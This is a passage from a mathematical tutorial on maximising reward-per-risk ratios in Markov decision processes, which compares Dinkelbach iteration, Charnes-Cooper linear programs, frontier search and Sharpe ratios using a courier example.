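Each solve halves the interval, so nine solves narrow it to less than 0.01. The number of solves is known in advance and doesn't depend on how many policies there are. But bisection alone would never reach exactly 2.4, and Dadush and colleagues note that the number of steps to an exact answer may depend on how many digits the input has. *Distributed Adaptive Signal Fusion for Fractional Programs* (2023) cites earlier work that found Newton's method faster than other root-finding methods for ratio problems.

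The two methods can also be combined. In 1991, Pardalos and Phillips proposed an interval version of Dinkelbach iteration. It raises the lower end by Newton's method and lowers the upper end to the point where a straight line between the two known points of F reaches zero. Since F is convex, the line lies on or above F between those points, so it reaches zero at or above κ\*. For the courier, F is 7.5 at κ = 0 and −3 at κ = 4, so the upper end moves from 4 to 2.86 while the lower end moves from 0 to 1.67.

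Chen, Zheng and Xia improve the lower end without extra computation. Solving the MDP at κ = 2.86 also produces a policy, fast-careful, whose ratio is 2.4. Since κ\* can't be lower than the ratio of an actual policy, the lower end can be raised to 2.4. They prove faster convergence when F is smooth, and the two bounds remain valid when F has kinks.

### Optimal nudging for reward rates

Dinkelbach iteration also applies when the denominator is time. *Optimal Nudging* gives the example of a game with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A cautious strategy always wins but takes 100 moves, so it averages 0.01 per move. A quick strategy wins 60% of its games and takes ten moves on average, so it averages 0.2/10 = 0.02 per move. If κ is subtracted for each move, the cautious strategy is better at κ = 0, with a value of 1 against 0.2. At κ = 0.01, its value falls to 0 and the quick strategy's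 to 0.1. At κ = 0.02, the quick strategy has a value of 0 and the cautious one −1.

*Optimal Nudging* first cuts a never-ending process into episodes. It picks a reference state that every policy keeps returning to, and each return ends one episode and starts the next. If every policy has only one set of recurring states, a policy's long-run reward per unit of time is the expected reward of an episode divided by its expected length. For a fixed κ, any method for ordinary episodic MDPs can then maximise reward minus κ times length. The value at the reference state is zero when κ is the best rate.

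The method updates κ differently from Dinkelbach iteration. It represents the policies as points in a triangle and chooses the next κ to minimize the largest remaining uncertainty about the best rate. The number of ordinary problems it must solve grows at most logarithmically with the desired precision and with an upper bound on the best rate.

Bisection can also stop early. If the same policy is best at two values of κ, and the value at the reference state is positive at one and negative at the other, that policy has the best ratio. This is because the difference between two policies' values of R − κD is linear in κ, so a policy that is best at both ends is best everywhere in between, including at κ\*. With this test, the courier's bisection could have stopped at κ = 2.5, since fast-careful was also best at κ = 2.

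According to *Optimal Nudging*, checking that every policy has a single set of recurring states is NP-hard in general, but if a suitable reference state exists, both finding it and doing the check take polynomial time. Sometimes a small change to the problem creates such a state. In the paper's queueing example, ten servers handle customers who pay 8, 4, 2 or 1, and the agent can accept or reject each customer. An optimal policy always accepts customers who pay 8 if a server is free, so removing the option to reject them doesn't change the best policies. It does guarantee that all the servers will be busy again and again, so "all busy" can be the reference state.

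The paper designed this method for learning from experience, but its rule for choosing κ works just as well when the model is known.

### When the risk can be negative

The proof divides by D, so it fails if some policies have negative risk. Suppose doing job B carefully includes a repair that prevents later accidents, so its risk is −4 instead of 2. Fast-careful then has a reward of 6 and a risk of −0.5, for a ratio of −12. The deterministic policy with the best ratio is fast-fast, still at 1.67. But at κ = 1.67, step 2 selects fast-careful, which has R − κD = 6.83, and κ drops to −12 instead of rising.

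If the risk of every policy is negative, we can change the sign of both totals and proceed as before. If the sign of D varies but R has a fixed sign, minimising D/R doesn't always work, although Ma and colleagues suggest it. In the example, every reward is positive and careful-careful has the smallest D/R, −0.5, but its R/D is only −2. For deterministic policies, we can instead treat those with positive risk and those with negative risk as two separate problems, as Ma and colleagues do when both signs vary.

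For randomised policies, the problem may have no solution. If the courier always does job A fast and does job B carefully 89% of the time, its risk is 0.05 and its ratio is 123. As that share approaches 90%, the risk approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit. Dadush and colleagues prove that over a polytope, the ratio is unbounded exactly when some point has zero risk and positive reward. They require only that the chosen policy has D > 0, and their version of Newton's method detects when no finite optimum exists.

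In the example, a repair that brings the risk below zero scores worse on the ratio than one that stops just above zero. If actions can reduce harm, R − λD with a chosen weight λ is a more sensible objective.

### The final κ as a price of risk

Dinkelbach iteration solves the same penalised problem as someone who tunes a safety penalty by hand, but it calculates the penalty from the rewards and risks. Suppose a fixed penalty is subtracted from the courier's reward for each unit of harm. With a penalty of 2.4, the net reward per episode is exactly zero for fast-careful, −0.6 for careful-careful, −3.3 for fast-fast and −3.9 for careful-fast. κ\* is therefore the highest penalty at which the courier can still avoid a negative net reward.

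This is not quite the same as the Lagrange multiplier λ in a constrained MDP. At a budget of 2.5, the risk of fast-careful, λ drops from 3 to 0.75, and the best ratio, 2.4, lies between those values.

The value of κ\* also explains two odd results from earlier. With a fixed fee of 3 per job, the best ratio κ\* rises to 4, but doing job A fast earns only 3 per unit of extra risk, so the courier slows down. If every policy has a negative reward, κ\* is also negative, so subtracting κ\*d rewards the agent for doing harm.

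### One linear program instead of a sequence

Charnes and Cooper published a different approach in 1962, which needs only one linear program. It divides the whole occupancy measure by the policy's risk:

y(s, a) = x(s, a)/D  and  t = 1/D.

The risk computed from y is always 1, so the reward computed from y is the ratio R/D. Applied to the discounted MDP, the transformation gives

maximise Σ r(s, a) y(s, a)

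subject to Σ d(s, a) y(s, a) = 1,

Σₐ y(s′, a) = ν(s′)t + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) y(s, a) for every state s′, with y(s, a) ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0.

For average reward, the program is even simpler. The original entries must sum to 1, so the rescaled entries sum to t. This constraint only defines t, so we can drop both the constraint and t. The new program then has "the risk equals 1" in place of "the entries sum to 1".

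For the courier, the solution is t = 0.4, with y = 0.2 for doing job A fast and y = 0.2 for doing job B carefully. The risk is 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 1 and the reward is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4. So for each unit of harm, the courier can run 0.4 episodes and earn 2.4. Dividing y by t gives back the occupancy measure of fast-careful.

The dual of this program finds the smallest κ for which some V satisfies

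V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − κd(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for all s and a, and Σ ν(s) V(s) ≤ 0.

The optimal reward-to-risk ratio is the smallest weight λ for which no policy has a positive value of reward minus λ times risk. Dinkelbach iteration stops at this λ. The linear program finds λ and the optimal policy together.

Ma and colleagues don't use this transformation because its equality constraint, that the total risk equals 1, doesn't fit the Bellman equation. The constraint connects all the states, so we can't optimise them one at a time. In the courier's program, a riskier action in job A means a smaller t, which makes the entries for job B smaller. If we remove the constraint and instead subtract κ times the risk from the reward, we can again optimise the states one at a time, but we have to find κ, which Dinkelbach iteration does.

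Zadorojniy and colleagues give a related reason why the complexity of ratio problems is still open. The linear program for a ratio differs from the one for an ordinary MDP, so fast algorithms for ordinary MDPs don't automatically work for ratio problems.

### Adding budgets and reward floors

Extra constraints are easy to add to the rescaled program. A condition Σ g(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ c on the original occupancy measure becomes

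Σ g(s, a) y(s, a) ≤ ct.

For a risk budget b, the left-hand side is 1, so the condition is bt ≥ 1. A reward floor R ≥ c becomes Σ r(s, a) y(s, a) ≥ ct. For example, with a floor of 6.75, the courier should do job A fast and do job B fast half the time. Its risk is then 3.5 and its ratio is 1.93.

Now let the courier maximise its ratio with a budget of b = 2. Fast-careful has a risk of 2.5, so it breaks the budget. The constraint requires t ≥ 0.5, and the solution is:

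| | A careful | A fast | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled entry y | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Original entry x = y/t | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

As before, the courier does job B carefully, and does job A fast half of the time, for a ratio of 2.25. The only deterministic policy within the budget is to do both jobs carefully, which gives a ratio of 2.00, so ruling out randomisation lowers the best ratio by a ninth.

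Dinkelbach iteration finds the same policy if step 2 solves a constrained MDP instead of an ordinary one. At κ = 0, the highest reward within the budget is 4.5, which gives a ratio of 2.25. At κ = 2.25, the best value of R − κD within the budget is zero, so the iteration stops.

The budget adds its own penalty per unit of risk to κ. In job A, careful and fast tie when the total penalty is 3 per unit, since 4 − 3 = 1 and 10 − 9 = 1. The ratio contributes 2.25 of this penalty and the budget contributes 0.75. As with any fixed penalty, dynamic programming finds that the two actions tie but doesn't determine how often to choose each one.

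### Choosing a method

All four methods require positive risk for every policy. The table shows what else they need, for n states with k actions each.

| Method | Also needs | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinkelbach iteration | an exact solver for R − κD | the best policy after finitely many steps | one ordinary MDP per step, usually few steps |
| Bisection | an interval that contains κ\* | κ\* to any chosen precision | one ordinary MDP each time the interval halves |
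| Optimal nudging | a reference state and an upper bound on κ\* | κ\* to any chosen precision, or the best policy if it stops early | at most a logarithmic number of episodic MDPs |
| Charnes-Cooper | the full model as a linear program | the best policy and κ\*, also with budgets and floors | one linear program with up to nk + 1 unknowns |

For a small MDP with several constraints, I would use the Charnes-Cooper program, because each constraint adds a row and the solution includes any randomisation the policy needs. Ma and colleagues note that mathematical programming usually doesn't scale to large MDPs. For those, Dinkelbach iteration is better because it can use any fast solver for ordinary MDPs and start each round from the previous policy.

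None of these methods directly handles R/D^ω with ω strictly between 0 and 1. Step 2 would have to maximise R − κD^ω, which is not a sum of per-step amounts. Dividing the occupancy measure by D^ω doesn't give a linear program either. Zadorojniy and colleagues instead trace the reward-risk frontier and compare the policies on it.

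## Searching the reward-risk frontier one action at a time

If we plot each policy's expected risk on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis, the points fill a polygon, because risk and reward are both linear in the occupancy measure. The plot is therefore a projection of the polytope of occupancy measures onto a plane. The courier's polygon is a parallelogram with corners at (1.5, 3), (2.5, 6), (4.5, 7.5) and (3.5, 4.5).

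Every corner of the polygon corresponds to a deterministic policy, but Luo and Pappas point out that a deterministic policy may not lie at a corner. For example, a courier who can do each of twenty jobs carefully or fast has more than a million deterministic policies, but the polygon has at most 40 corners. Nearly all of the policies lie elsewhere in the polygon.

The reward-risk frontier is the part of the upper boundary that rises from left to right. For the courier, it runs from careful-careful through fast-careful to fast-fast. Careful-fast is also a corner of the polygon, but it is on the lower side because fast-careful has more reward and less risk.

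The slope λ of each edge of the frontier is the extra reward per unit of extra risk, which is 3 on the first edge and 0.75 on the second. The slopes always fall from left to right because the upper boundary of the polygon bends downwards. Luo, Li and Pappas (2025), in *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications*, use the same slope to measure how much a system gains from a little more communication.

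### Neighbouring corners differ in one state

An edge of the polygon usually comes from a single edge of the polytope, whose ends are two deterministic policies that differ in one state. So if we know one corner of the frontier, we can find the next by changing one action.

This can fail if two changes have the same slope. Suppose doing job B fast earned the courier 14 instead of 5. Doing either job fast would then add 3 units of reward per unit of extra risk, and all four deterministic policies would lie on one line. The only corners would be careful-careful and fast-fast, which differ in both jobs.

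Such coincidences are rare. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, in discounted problems, neighbouring corners differ in one state for almost all transition probabilities and rewards. If we drew those numbers at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exception would be zero. "Pareto front" is the usual name for the frontier, especially when there are more than two objectives.

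To prove this, they blend two deterministic policies by mixing their action probabilities in each state. The blends trace a straight line between the two points if the policies differ in one state, but in almost every MDP they trace a curve if the policies differ in several. Blends of the two policies at the ends of an edge of the polygon must form a straight line, so those policies can differ in only one state.

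One step of this proof fails for the courier. The courier's actions don't affect which job comes next, so even the blends of careful-careful and fast-fast form a straight line. But that line runs through the parallelogram's interior, so neighbouring corners still differ in the action for only one job.

### Why a corner has the best ratio

The ratio R/D is the slope of the line from the origin to a policy's point. To find the best ratio, we rotate a vertical line clockwise about the origin until it touches the polygon. For the courier, the line touches at fast-careful, where it is R = 2.4D. A line that touches a polygon from outside always touches a corner, so some deterministic policy has the best ratio.

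The same argument applies to R/D^ω with ω between 0 and 1. Let κ be the largest value of R/D^ω among the corners. Then every corner is on or below the curve R = κD^ω. For positive rewards, this curve is straight or bends downwards, so the region on or below it is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its points. Every policy's point is a weighted average of the corners, so no policy is above the curve.

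Zadorojniy and colleagues argue edge by edge instead. Along an edge, reward is a linear function of risk, R = cD + e, so the objective is (cD + e)/D^ω. They state that this has no interior peak but leave out the calculation. Its derivative with respect to D is

[(1 − ω)cD − ωe] / D^(ω+1).

Reward rises with risk on the frontier, so c is positive. When ω is below 1, the bracket increases with D, so its sign can change only from negative to positive along an edge. This means the objective can dip inside an edge but can't peak there. When ω = 1, the bracket is constant, so the ratio moves in one direction along the whole edge.

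For ω above 1, the bracket decreases with D, so the score can peak partway along an edge. On the courier's first edge, R = 3D − 1.5. With ω = 1.3, the bracket is 1.95 − 0.9D, which is zero at D ≈ 2.17. The policy at that point does job A fast two thirds of the time and scores 1.830, compared with 1.823 for fast-careful and 1.771 for careful-careful.

An exponent above 1 doesn't always require randomisation. For the courier, fast-careful remains the best policy up to ω = 1.25, and careful-careful is best from ω = 1.5. A randomised policy is strictly better only between these values.

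### The algorithm

Since the best policy is at a corner of the frontier, we can visit the corners in order and keep the best one. Zadorojniy and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Find a deterministic policy with the lowest risk, by solving an ordinary MDP that minimises D. Record its reward and risk.
2. List all deterministic policies that differ from the current one in exactly one state and have more risk.
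3. For each of them, divide the extra reward by the extra risk. Move to the policy with the largest result and record it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no single change raises the risk.
5. Return the recorded policy with the highest R/D^ω.

For the courier, the algorithm makes two moves:

| Current policy | R | D | Slopes of the changes that raise risk | R/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | 3 | 1.5 | A fast: 3, B fast: 0.75 | 2.00 |
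| fast-careful | 6 | 2.5 | B fast: 0.75 | 2.40 |
| fast-fast | 7.5 | 4.5 | none | 1.67 |

It returns fast-careful for the plain ratio. With ω = 0.25, it would visit the same three policies but return fast-fast.

Taking the steepest change at each corner is enough to follow the polygon's upper boundary. No policy with more risk than the current corner can lie above the line through the next edge, so no single change can be steeper than that edge. The next corner is a single change away, so the steepest change has the same slope as the edge and stays on the boundary.

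The method goes back to *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Controlled Queues*, in which Zadorojniy, Even and Shwartz (2009) used it to solve ordinary MDPs. They turned the MDP into a continuum of constrained MDPs and showed that their optimal policies form a path through the deterministic policies. An optimal policy for the original problem lies somewhere on this path.

The loop continues past the policy with the most reward. If doing job B fast earned only 1, the algorithm would still make that change because it raises the risk, even though the slope would be −0.25. A policy with more risk and less reward can't have a better ratio, so we can safely stop once the steepest slope is zero or negative.

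For the plain ratio, we can stop even earlier. A move raises R/D only if its slope is above the current ratio, and the slopes keep falling. At fast-careful, the next slope is 0.75 and the ratio is 2.4, so every later policy has a lower ratio.

This shortcut doesn't work for smaller ω. Suppose job B comes in two versions, each appearing in a quarter of the episodes, and doing them fast earns 5.04 and 4.96 instead of 5. With ω = 0.36, the four recorded policies score 2.593, 4.314, 4.306 and 4.364. A search that stopped at the first decline would return the second policy and miss the fourth, which is the best.

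### What the assumptions rule out

Zadorojniy and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best policy, including among randomised ones, under three assumptions:

- **Uniqueness:** if a deterministic policy earns the most reward for its level of risk, no other deterministic policy, and no policy that randomises between two actions in one state, earns as much at that risk.
- **Irreducibility:** under every deterministic policy, the agent can get from any state to any other.
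- **Positiveness:** every policy has positive expected reward and positive expected risk.

Exact ties are common in designed problems. For example, a robot on an empty grid can go right and then down, or down and then right, with the same reward and risk. Adding tiny random numbers to the rewards and harm costs breaks these ties, although two policies may still look equal because of rounding.

The uniqueness assumption doesn't cover one kind of tie. Suppose the courier can also do job B lazily, with the same risk as doing it carefully but a reward of 1 instead of 2. Careful-careful and careful-lazy then both have the lowest possible risk, and step 1 may return either. If it returns careful-lazy, the algorithm never corrects the mistake, because switching from lazy to careful doesn't raise the risk. It then finds a best ratio of 5.5/2.5 = 2.2 instead of 2.4.

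The uniqueness assumption still holds here, because careful-lazy earns less than careful-careful at the same risk. The solution is to choose the policy with the most reward among those with the least risk. This matters because safety problems often have mostly harmless actions, so many policies may tie for the lowest risk.

Irreducibility is a stronger restriction. Suppose the courier can respond to job A by driving to a depot, where it chooses between a slow load (reward 1, risk 2) and a quick load (reward 20, risk 4). The drive has no reward or risk. The best policy is to take the quick load and do job B carefully, which gives a ratio of 11/3 ≈ 3.67.

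The algorithm misses this policy because reaching it requires changing two actions at once. It starts with careful-careful and a slow load planned at the depot. Changing the load alone has no effect, because the courier never goes to the depot, and going there for a slow load lowers the reward. The algorithm therefore visits the same three policies as before and returns a ratio of 2.4.

Zadorojniy and colleagues suggest adding small probabilities of moving between some state, normally the initial one, and all the others. Suppose the courier starts at the depot in 1% of episodes. Switching to the quick load now has a slope of 19/2 = 9.5, so the algorithm makes this change first. Going to the depot then has a slope of 16/3 ≈ 5.33, so the algorithm makes that change second and reaches the best policy. The drawback is that the added probabilities change the problem slightly, and some important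 comparisons then depend on very small numbers.

Li and colleagues avoid the same difficulty by assuming that the agent has a positive probability of starting in every state. Luo and Pappas assume only that every policy settles into a single set of recurring states, so a policy may leave other states unvisited. A corner can then represent several policies. Careful-careful is one change away from the best policy if the quick load is planned, but two if the slow load is planned. A search under this weaker assumption must therefore choose actions in unvisited states carefully.

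Rewards do not always need to be positive. For the plain ratio, they can have any sign as long as every policy has positive risk. For ω between 0 and 1, it is enough that at least one policy has a reward of zero or more. If all rewards are negative, a randomised policy may be best. For example, with ω = 0.5, policies with (D, R) = (0.25, −1.25) and (4, −5) both score −2.5. Mixing them with a weight of one fifth on the second gives a risk of 1 and a reward of −2, for a better score of −2.

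### Monotone risk and the number of steps

The three assumptions make the algorithm correct but don't make it fast. For that, Zadorojniy and colleagues add a fourth, monotonicity. It says that the actions a₁, …, aₖ have a fixed order of risk:

D(π with a₁ in s) < D(π with a₂ in s) < … < D(π with aₖ in s), for every policy π and every state s.

Their motivation is finance, where investing more is riskier than investing less. The courier example also satisfies the assumption, because doing a job fast is riskier than doing it carefully, however the courier does the other job.

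The algorithm starts by taking a₁ in every state, which has the lowest risk because of monotonicity. Each step raises the risk, so by monotonicity it must replace one state's action with a later one in the order. This can happen at most k − 1 times in each of the n states, so the algorithm takes at most n(k − 1) steps. For 20 states with two actions each, the limit is 20 steps.

Each step has at most nk candidates. Two neighbouring policies have transition matrices that differ in one column, so a standard formula can update the inverse of the matrix in about n² operations instead of recomputing it. Multiplying the number of steps by the candidates per step and the operations per candidate gives a running time of O(n⁴k²). This bound depends only on the number of states and actions, so the algorithm is strongly polynomial.

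Zadorojniy and colleagues suggest that the true bound is O(n³k²), because their algorithm seems to be equivalent to a version of the simplex method. The simplex method solves a linear program by moving between corners of the polytope of feasible solutions, and the Gass-Saaty shadow-vertex rule makes it follow the outline of the polytope's two-dimensional projection, or shadow. In *Strong polynomiality of the Gass-Saaty shadow-vertex pivoting rule for controlled random walks*, Even and Zadorojniy (2012) prove the O(n³k²) bound for a subclass of MDPs called controlled random walks. For these MDPs, the number of steps grows linearly with the number of states and doesn't depend on the discount factor.

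We can see where the missing factor of n comes from. Post and Ye (2013), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, define the gain of an action as the improvement from taking it once and then following the current policy. If we make the change permanent, the total reward changes by this gain times the number of visits to the state under the new policy. The total risk changes in the same way, with the same number of visits. When we divide one by the other, the visits cancel:

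slope = gain in reward / gain in risk.

This is why the courier's slope for job A is 6/2 = 3, however often the job comes up. We can therefore compute all nk slopes from the values of the current policy, without evaluating each neighbour separately. This takes about n²k operations per step, and there are at most nk steps, so the total is O(n³k²).

The monotonicity assumption is easy to satisfy when an action's harm occurs immediately, but hard when the harm depends on later decisions. In the depot example, doing job A fast has a risk of 3, while going to the depot has a risk of 2 with the slow load and 4 with the quick load, so the two actions have no fixed order of risk. This is probably typical for an agent that has to plan ahead. The assumption also requires strict inequalities, so it fails if two actions in a state are equally risky.

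### How many corners a frontier can have

Without monotonicity, the algorithm may replace an action and return to it later, so the bound of n(k − 1) steps no longer applies. The running time then depends on the number of corners, which can be very large.

Shortest-path problems provide the clearest evidence. A road network is an MDP in which every action leads to a known next place. If each road has a travel time and a risk, we can count how often the best route changes as we vary the weight on risk. Each change corresponds to an edge between two corners of the frontier. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) credits Carstensen with networks of n places in which the number of best routes grows like n to a power proportional to log n, and Gusfield with a matching upper bound.

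This grows faster than any polynomial in n but slower than an exponential. With n = 1,024 and a base-2 logarithm, n^(log n) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Any method that lists every corner therefore takes more than polynomial time on some MDPs.

*Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (Gajjar and Radhakrishnan, 2018) proves the same lower bound on the number of corners for networks that can be drawn without crossing roads. The construction starts with a small network that has one best route and repeatedly combines copies of it. According to the survey, each round multiplies the number of places by a constant and the number of best routes by a factor that grows linearly with n. After about log n rounds, the network has n^(log n) best routes but still only a polynomial number of places.

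Such examples need large numbers. In *An Algorithm for Linear Parametric Minimum Cycle Mean Problem*, Nishida (2026) studies long-run averages in networks where every move has a known result and every risk is a whole number of size at most W. A deterministic policy ends up in a cycle of at most n moves, so its average risk is a whole number of size at most nW divided by a whole number up to n. There are on the order of n²W such fractions. Each corner of the frontier has a different average risk, so the number of corners is at most on the order of n²W. If a designer rates every harm as a whole number from 0 to 10, the frontier of such a network has at most on the order of n² corners.

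Nishida's algorithm also moves along the frontier by taking the best ratio of two changes, one link at a time. It runs in O((m + n log n)n²W) time for a network with m links. This bound isn't strongly polynomial because it depends on W.

| Problem | Number of frontier corners |
|---|---|
| MDP with monotone risk | at most n(k − 1) + 1 |
| Known next states, long-run average, whole-number risks up to W | at most on the order of n²W |
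| Shortest paths with any numbers | up to n to a power proportional to log n |
| General linear programs | can be exponential |

For the last row, *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010) credits Murty with showing that the optimal solution of a linear program can change exponentially many times as one parameter varies. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Many Pivot Rules for the Simplex Method* (2024) constructs linear programs in which every rule that follows a shadow needs exponentially many steps, even if it can choose the shadow. Those programs don't have to come from MDPs, so they don't establish the worst case for an MDP's frontier.

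### Exact searches with more than two objectives

A designer may want to keep several kinds of harm separate, such as injuries, damage and energy use. The frontier is then a surface instead of a chain of edges. Li and colleagues search it in a similar way:

1. Give every objective a positive weight and solve the resulting ordinary MDP. The optimal deterministic policy is the first corner.
2. Evaluate all policies that differ from the current corner in one state, and discard those that another one beats on every objective.
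3. Compute the convex hull of the remaining points and the current corner, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Keep the faces that touch the current corner.
4. Use a small linear program to check which of these faces belong to the frontier. Add their corners to the list of corners to visit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every corner on the list.

In the courier example, weighting reward and risk equally means maximising R − D, which gives fast-careful. Its two neighbours are careful-careful and fast-fast, and both edges are on the frontier. From each, the only other neighbour is careful-fast, which has lower reward and higher risk than fast-careful. The search then stops, having found the complete frontier.

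The hull in step 3 uses only neighbouring policies, but Li and colleagues prove that it has the same faces at the current corner as the full polytope. They also prove that an edge on the frontier connects every frontier corner to another, unless there is only one corner. That result alone doesn't rule out separate groups of corners, but with only reward and risk there can't be any, because the frontier is a single chain.

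With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners with straight lines gives the whole frontier. Finding the corners isn't always enough with three, because a corner may belong to an edge of the frontier even though none of the flat faces around that corner are part of the frontier. Li and colleagues found such a corner in an MDP with four states and three actions, which is why step 4 checks edges as well as faces.

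They compared their method with two others. One is an exhaustive method that evaluates every deterministic policy and computes the hull of those that no other policy dominates. On problems with three objectives, five or eight states, and five to seven actions, their method and the exhaustive one both found the full frontier, but the exhaustive method's running time grew much faster. With eight states and seven actions, there are already 5.8 million deterministic policies.

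The other method, Optimistic Linear Support, repeatedly picks new weights and solves an ordinary MDP for them. For N corners, it needs on the order of N solves and N² comparisons between weights, whereas Li and colleagues' method solves only one MDP. On problems with four objectives, Optimistic Linear Support slowed down sharply when the number of states and actions increased slightly, while their method slowed down less. They plot these savings as curves and don't summarise them in a single number.

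The savings may not carry over to large problems. With eight states and seven actions, each corner has 48 neighbours to evaluate, whereas policy iteration typically solves an entire MDP in five to ten evaluations. Solving the MDP again may therefore take less computation than evaluating all the neighbours, unless we reuse calculations between them. Some of the measured advantage may come from avoiding the comparisons between weights.

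Luo and Pappas provide the corresponding geometry for long-run averages. Their example shows how much computation a problem's structure can save, though they don't give a general search algorithm or report running times. A sensor decides when to send an update over an unreliable channel, trading estimation error against transmission rate. For any penalty per transmission, the best policy is to transmit once the time since the last update reaches a threshold. Each corner of the frontier is therefore a threshold policy, and its neighbours are the next lower and next higher thresholds. We can trace the frontier by raising the threshold one step at a time, without solving any MDPs.

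One application is to a pendubot, a two-link robot arm that is hard to balance. When 30% of transmissions get through, one threshold policy is optimal for every penalty weight between 108.7 and 178.1. Searching for the frontier by trying many weights in this range would find the same policy every time.

### Local search on the ratio

We can maximize the plain ratio without following the frontier. We start from any deterministic policy, make any change to a single action that improves R/D, and repeat until no such change exists. If the agent visits every state under every policy, the result is the best policy.

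To see why, let κ be the current policy's ratio, as in Dinkelbach iteration. Then R − κD is zero for the current policy and positive for any policy with a higher ratio. Because R − κD is linear on the polytope, at least one edge from any corner that isn't optimal leads to a higher value. The policy at the other end of that edge differs in one state and has R − κD > 0, so its ratio is above κ. The search therefore stops only at the best ratio, and it must stop because every change raises the ratio and there are finitely many policies.

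The condition that every state is visited is essential. In the depot example, local search gets stuck at fast-careful, because switching to a quick load changes nothing when the policy never goes to the depot, and driving to the depot for a slow load lowers the ratio. Dinkelbach iteration finds the ratio of 3.67 because it uses dynamic programming, which computes the best action at the depot whether or not the current policy goes there.

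Local search can also be slow. Plain reward maximisation is a special case of the ratio problem in which every policy has the same risk, so slow examples for plain rewards apply here too. Post and Ye explain that the simplex method on an MDP's linear program is policy iteration that makes one change at a time, and its speed depends on the rule for choosing the change. With Bland's rule, we number the possible changes and always take the first one that improves the policy. *A unified worst case for classical simplex and policy iteration pivot rules* (2023) constructs deterministic MDPs in which Bland's rule takes exponentially many steps.

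Dantzig's rule changes one action at a time, choosing the change with the largest gain. Post and Ye prove that if every action leads to a known next state, this rule needs at most on the order of n³m² log² n steps for any discount factor, where m is the total number of actions. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends this result to average rewards and shows that Howard's policy iteration, which changes the actions in all states at once, can take exponentially many steps on the same kind of problem. Making one change at a time can therefore be much faster in the worst case.

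These bounds are for a fixed reward function. In a local search on the ratio, κ rises with every change, so the reward r − κd, which determines the gains, changes too. The bounds therefore don't carry over directly.

### What the frontier adds to Dinkelbach iteration

Dinkelbach iteration finds only the policy with the best R/D. It can skip most of the frontier, which helps if we need only that policy. In the 5 × 5 grids that Zadorojniy and colleagues tested, the best policy was about 15 steps along the frontier on average, and a larger problem may have far more corners along the way.

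But computing the full frontier solves many problems at once. For every ω between 0 and 1, one of the courier's three recorded policies maximizes R/D^ω, a problem that Dinkelbach iteration can't solve directly. For every risk budget or reward floor, the best policy is either one of the three or a mixture of two neighbouring ones. The designer can therefore change the exponent, the budget or the floor later without recomputing the frontier.

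The slopes also show how sensitive the choice of policy is to the penalty. Fast-careful is the best policy for every penalty between 0.75 and 3 per unit of harm, so a designer who knows only that the right penalty is between 1 and 2 can safely choose fast-careful.

We can also find the frontier with dynamic programming instead of changing one action at a time. Nishida describes the Eisner-Severance method, which refines an approximation of the optimal value by repeatedly solving the problem for a fixed parameter. For the courier, we start with the two ends of the frontier, careful-careful and fast-fast. The line between them has a slope of 1.5, so we maximise R − 1.5D and find fast-careful, which lies above the line. Solving again with the slopes of the two new edges, 3 and 0.75, finds no policy above either edge, so the frontier is complete.

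For N corners, this method requires solving 2N − 1 ordinary MDPs, or five for the courier. It doesn't require monotonicity or irreducibility, and it would find the quick load at the depot. It is probably the safer choice when the problem involves only reward and risk and a fast solver for ordinary MDPs is available.

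## When the risk is a variance

The Sharpe ratio is the mean reward minus the best riskless return, divided by the standard deviation. It combines both obstacles to dynamic programming, the fraction and the risk measure.

For the courier, let each job be one step of a process that never ends, with a new coin flip before every job. No policy is riskless, so there is nothing to subtract:

| Policy | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | R/D |
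|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| fast-careful | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.40 |
| careful-fast | 4.5 | 0.5 | **9.0** | 1.29 |
| fast-fast | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.67 |

Careful-fast has the best Sharpe ratio because its rewards of 4 and 5 hardly vary, even though it has the worst reward per unit of harm.

The Sharpe ratio can also fall when a reward increases. If doing job B fast paid 6 instead of 5, careful-fast would earn 5 on average, but its standard deviation would double to 1 and its ratio would fall from 9 to 5. If the mean is μ and the variance is V, a small increase in a reward improves the ratio only if that reward is less than V/μ above the mean. For careful-fast, V/μ is about 0.06, but job B pays 0.5 above the mean.

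### Single rewards or the total

The variance in this table is the steady-state variance, the long-run average of (r − η)², where r is the reward of a single step and η is the long-run average reward. In terms of the occupancy measure, it equals

Σ r(s, a)² x(s, a) − (Σ r(s, a) x(s, a))².

The variance of the total return measures how much the sum of all rewards varies between runs. It also depends on how rewards at different steps are correlated, so x doesn't determine it.

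The steady-state variance and the variance of the total can be very different. *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) describes a video stream that delivers 6 megabits every third second and nothing in between. The average is 2 megabits per second and the steady-state variance is (16 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8. But every three-second cycle delivers exactly 6 megabits, so the total over any number of full cycles has zero variance.

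A fund manager whose clients look only at the year's result should care about the total, while a steady flow matters more to a video viewer.

Brázdil and colleagues also separate the variation within a run from the variation between runs. If a single coin toss decides whether a viewer gets 1 or 3 megabits every second, the rate is constant within each run, but the averages of different runs have a variance of 1. Their "hybrid variance", which is the same quantity as the steady-state variance, measures deviations from the overall mean and so includes both kinds of variation.

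### Why the variance of a total is hard

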